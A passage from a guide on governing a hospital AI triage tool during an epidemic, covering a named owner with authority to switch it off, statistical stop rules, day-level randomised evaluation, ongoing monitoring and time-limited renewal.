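One named clinician is responsible for the tool, with a deputy for nights and weekends, and either can switch it off without asking a committee. The hospital should record their names in a register that every ward can see. NSW Health's *AI system implementation issues and risk mitigation*, an Australian government review of the evidence, recommends such a register, which would list the version, the people responsible, the authorised users, the last review date and the local validation results. The review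 warns that many of its recommendations come from experts or policy and have not been tested in practice.

The stop rule should leave little room for argument. The owner switches the tool off immediately if the version changes without consent, if results stop arriving for an hour, or if a wrong score contributes to serious harm. To detect gradual failure, the hospital can count misses. For example, if it approved the tool at a sensitivity of 90%, it could review each successive group of 35 patients who had the outcome and pause the tool if seven or more were missed.

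A tool that still catches 90% would trigger a pause in about one group in 18, and one that had fallen to 75% would trigger it in about four groups in five. At 40 patients a day, 26% of them with the outcome, each group takes four days, so the hospital would pause a sound tool about once every ten weeks, which is tolerable. Raising the limit to eight misses would cut false pauses to about one group in 50, but it would catch the worse tool in only two groups in three.

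During the silent trial, staff should practise switching the tool off so they know how to return to ordinary triage on a busy night.

### Switching the tool on and off at random

Limited use can also show whether the tool helps patients, which is the question Daniels and Oakden-Rayner asked. Randomising individual patients needs software that can hide some results, and staff who see the tool's result for one patient may treat the next one differently. Randomising days is simpler, and LungIMPACT showed that NHS hospitals could do it.

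The data scientist randomly chooses two of the four Mondays in a four-week period, two of the four Tuesdays and so on. Staff see the tool's output on those 14 days, and on the other 14 it runs with its output hidden. Each patient is counted under the day they arrived, even if they stay into the next. Choosing the days this way keeps weekends balanced and prevents managers from turning the tool on only when the department is overwhelmed, which would make it look harmful.

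The hospital can also use the silent days to measure the tool's accuracy. The scores cannot affect care on those days, so the measurement avoids the distortion that arises once staff act on a score.

The main outcome should be one the tool could change within hours, such as the time from arrival to oxygen, isolation or a doctor's assessment. If the daily median typically varies by 20 minutes from day to day, comparing 14 days with the tool to 14 days without it will give the difference to within about 15 minutes, which is enough to detect a reduction of half an hour but not one of five minutes.

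A four-week trial in one hospital is too small to show an effect on deaths. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in mortality from 10% to 8%, a trial needs about 3,200 patients in each group, which would take 160 days at 40 patients a day. Randomising by day raises the number somewhat, because patients who arrive on the same day share the same staff and crowding. Ten hospitals of that size using one protocol could reach 6,400 patients in a little over two weeks.

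### Monitoring and renewal

Hospitals tend to check a tool thoroughly before launch and then lose track of it. Digital Health Insights' *Health systems stood up AI governance for launch* (2026) reports that almost every health system now has an intake committee, but that they give much weaker answers when asked who is checking the same tool 18 months later. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a research review, also found little direct evidence of how organisations monitor or retire their models.

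During an epidemic, the triage tool's owner should check the share of patients flagged, missing results and the latest count of misses every week. The share of patients flagged gave early warning of trouble with Epic's sepsis alert. A clinician should read the records of all missed patients and a sample of the false alarms. The Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI recommend more frequent monitoring for tools that bear more directly on decisions about care. They also advise hospitals to report AI safety events confidentially to an independent organisation, so that others can learn from them.

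Clinicians may not have time to read all the records. In *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance*, Flanders, Peng and colleagues (2025) tried using language models for part of the work. They used 29,766 head scans from 14 hospitals, all processed by a commercial tool that detects bleeding in the skull. Nine language models read the radiologists' conclusions and recorded whether each reported a bleed.

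Using language models to check the tool against radiologists' reports saves labour but is not yet reliable enough to trigger a stop rule. The best models had an AUROC of 0.78 against a human reading of 1,490 reports, although the sample was harder than average because the tool and the models disagreed on most of those reports. Some models counted bruises on the scalp as bleeding inside the skull, and 14% of the reports that people checked were too vague or incomplete to classify. The radiologists had also seen the tool's result before writing, so their reports were not an independent check. A hospital could use language models to pick out likely disagreements for a clinician to read, and calculate the tool's sensitivity from the clinician's answers.

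The permission expires on day 42. To renew it, the medical director needs the tool's accuracy during the silent days, the difference in time to care, the list of harms and the owner's recommendation. Each renewal should last at most four weeks while the disease, the treatments or the mix of patients is still changing. If nobody signs the renewal, the owner switches the tool off.
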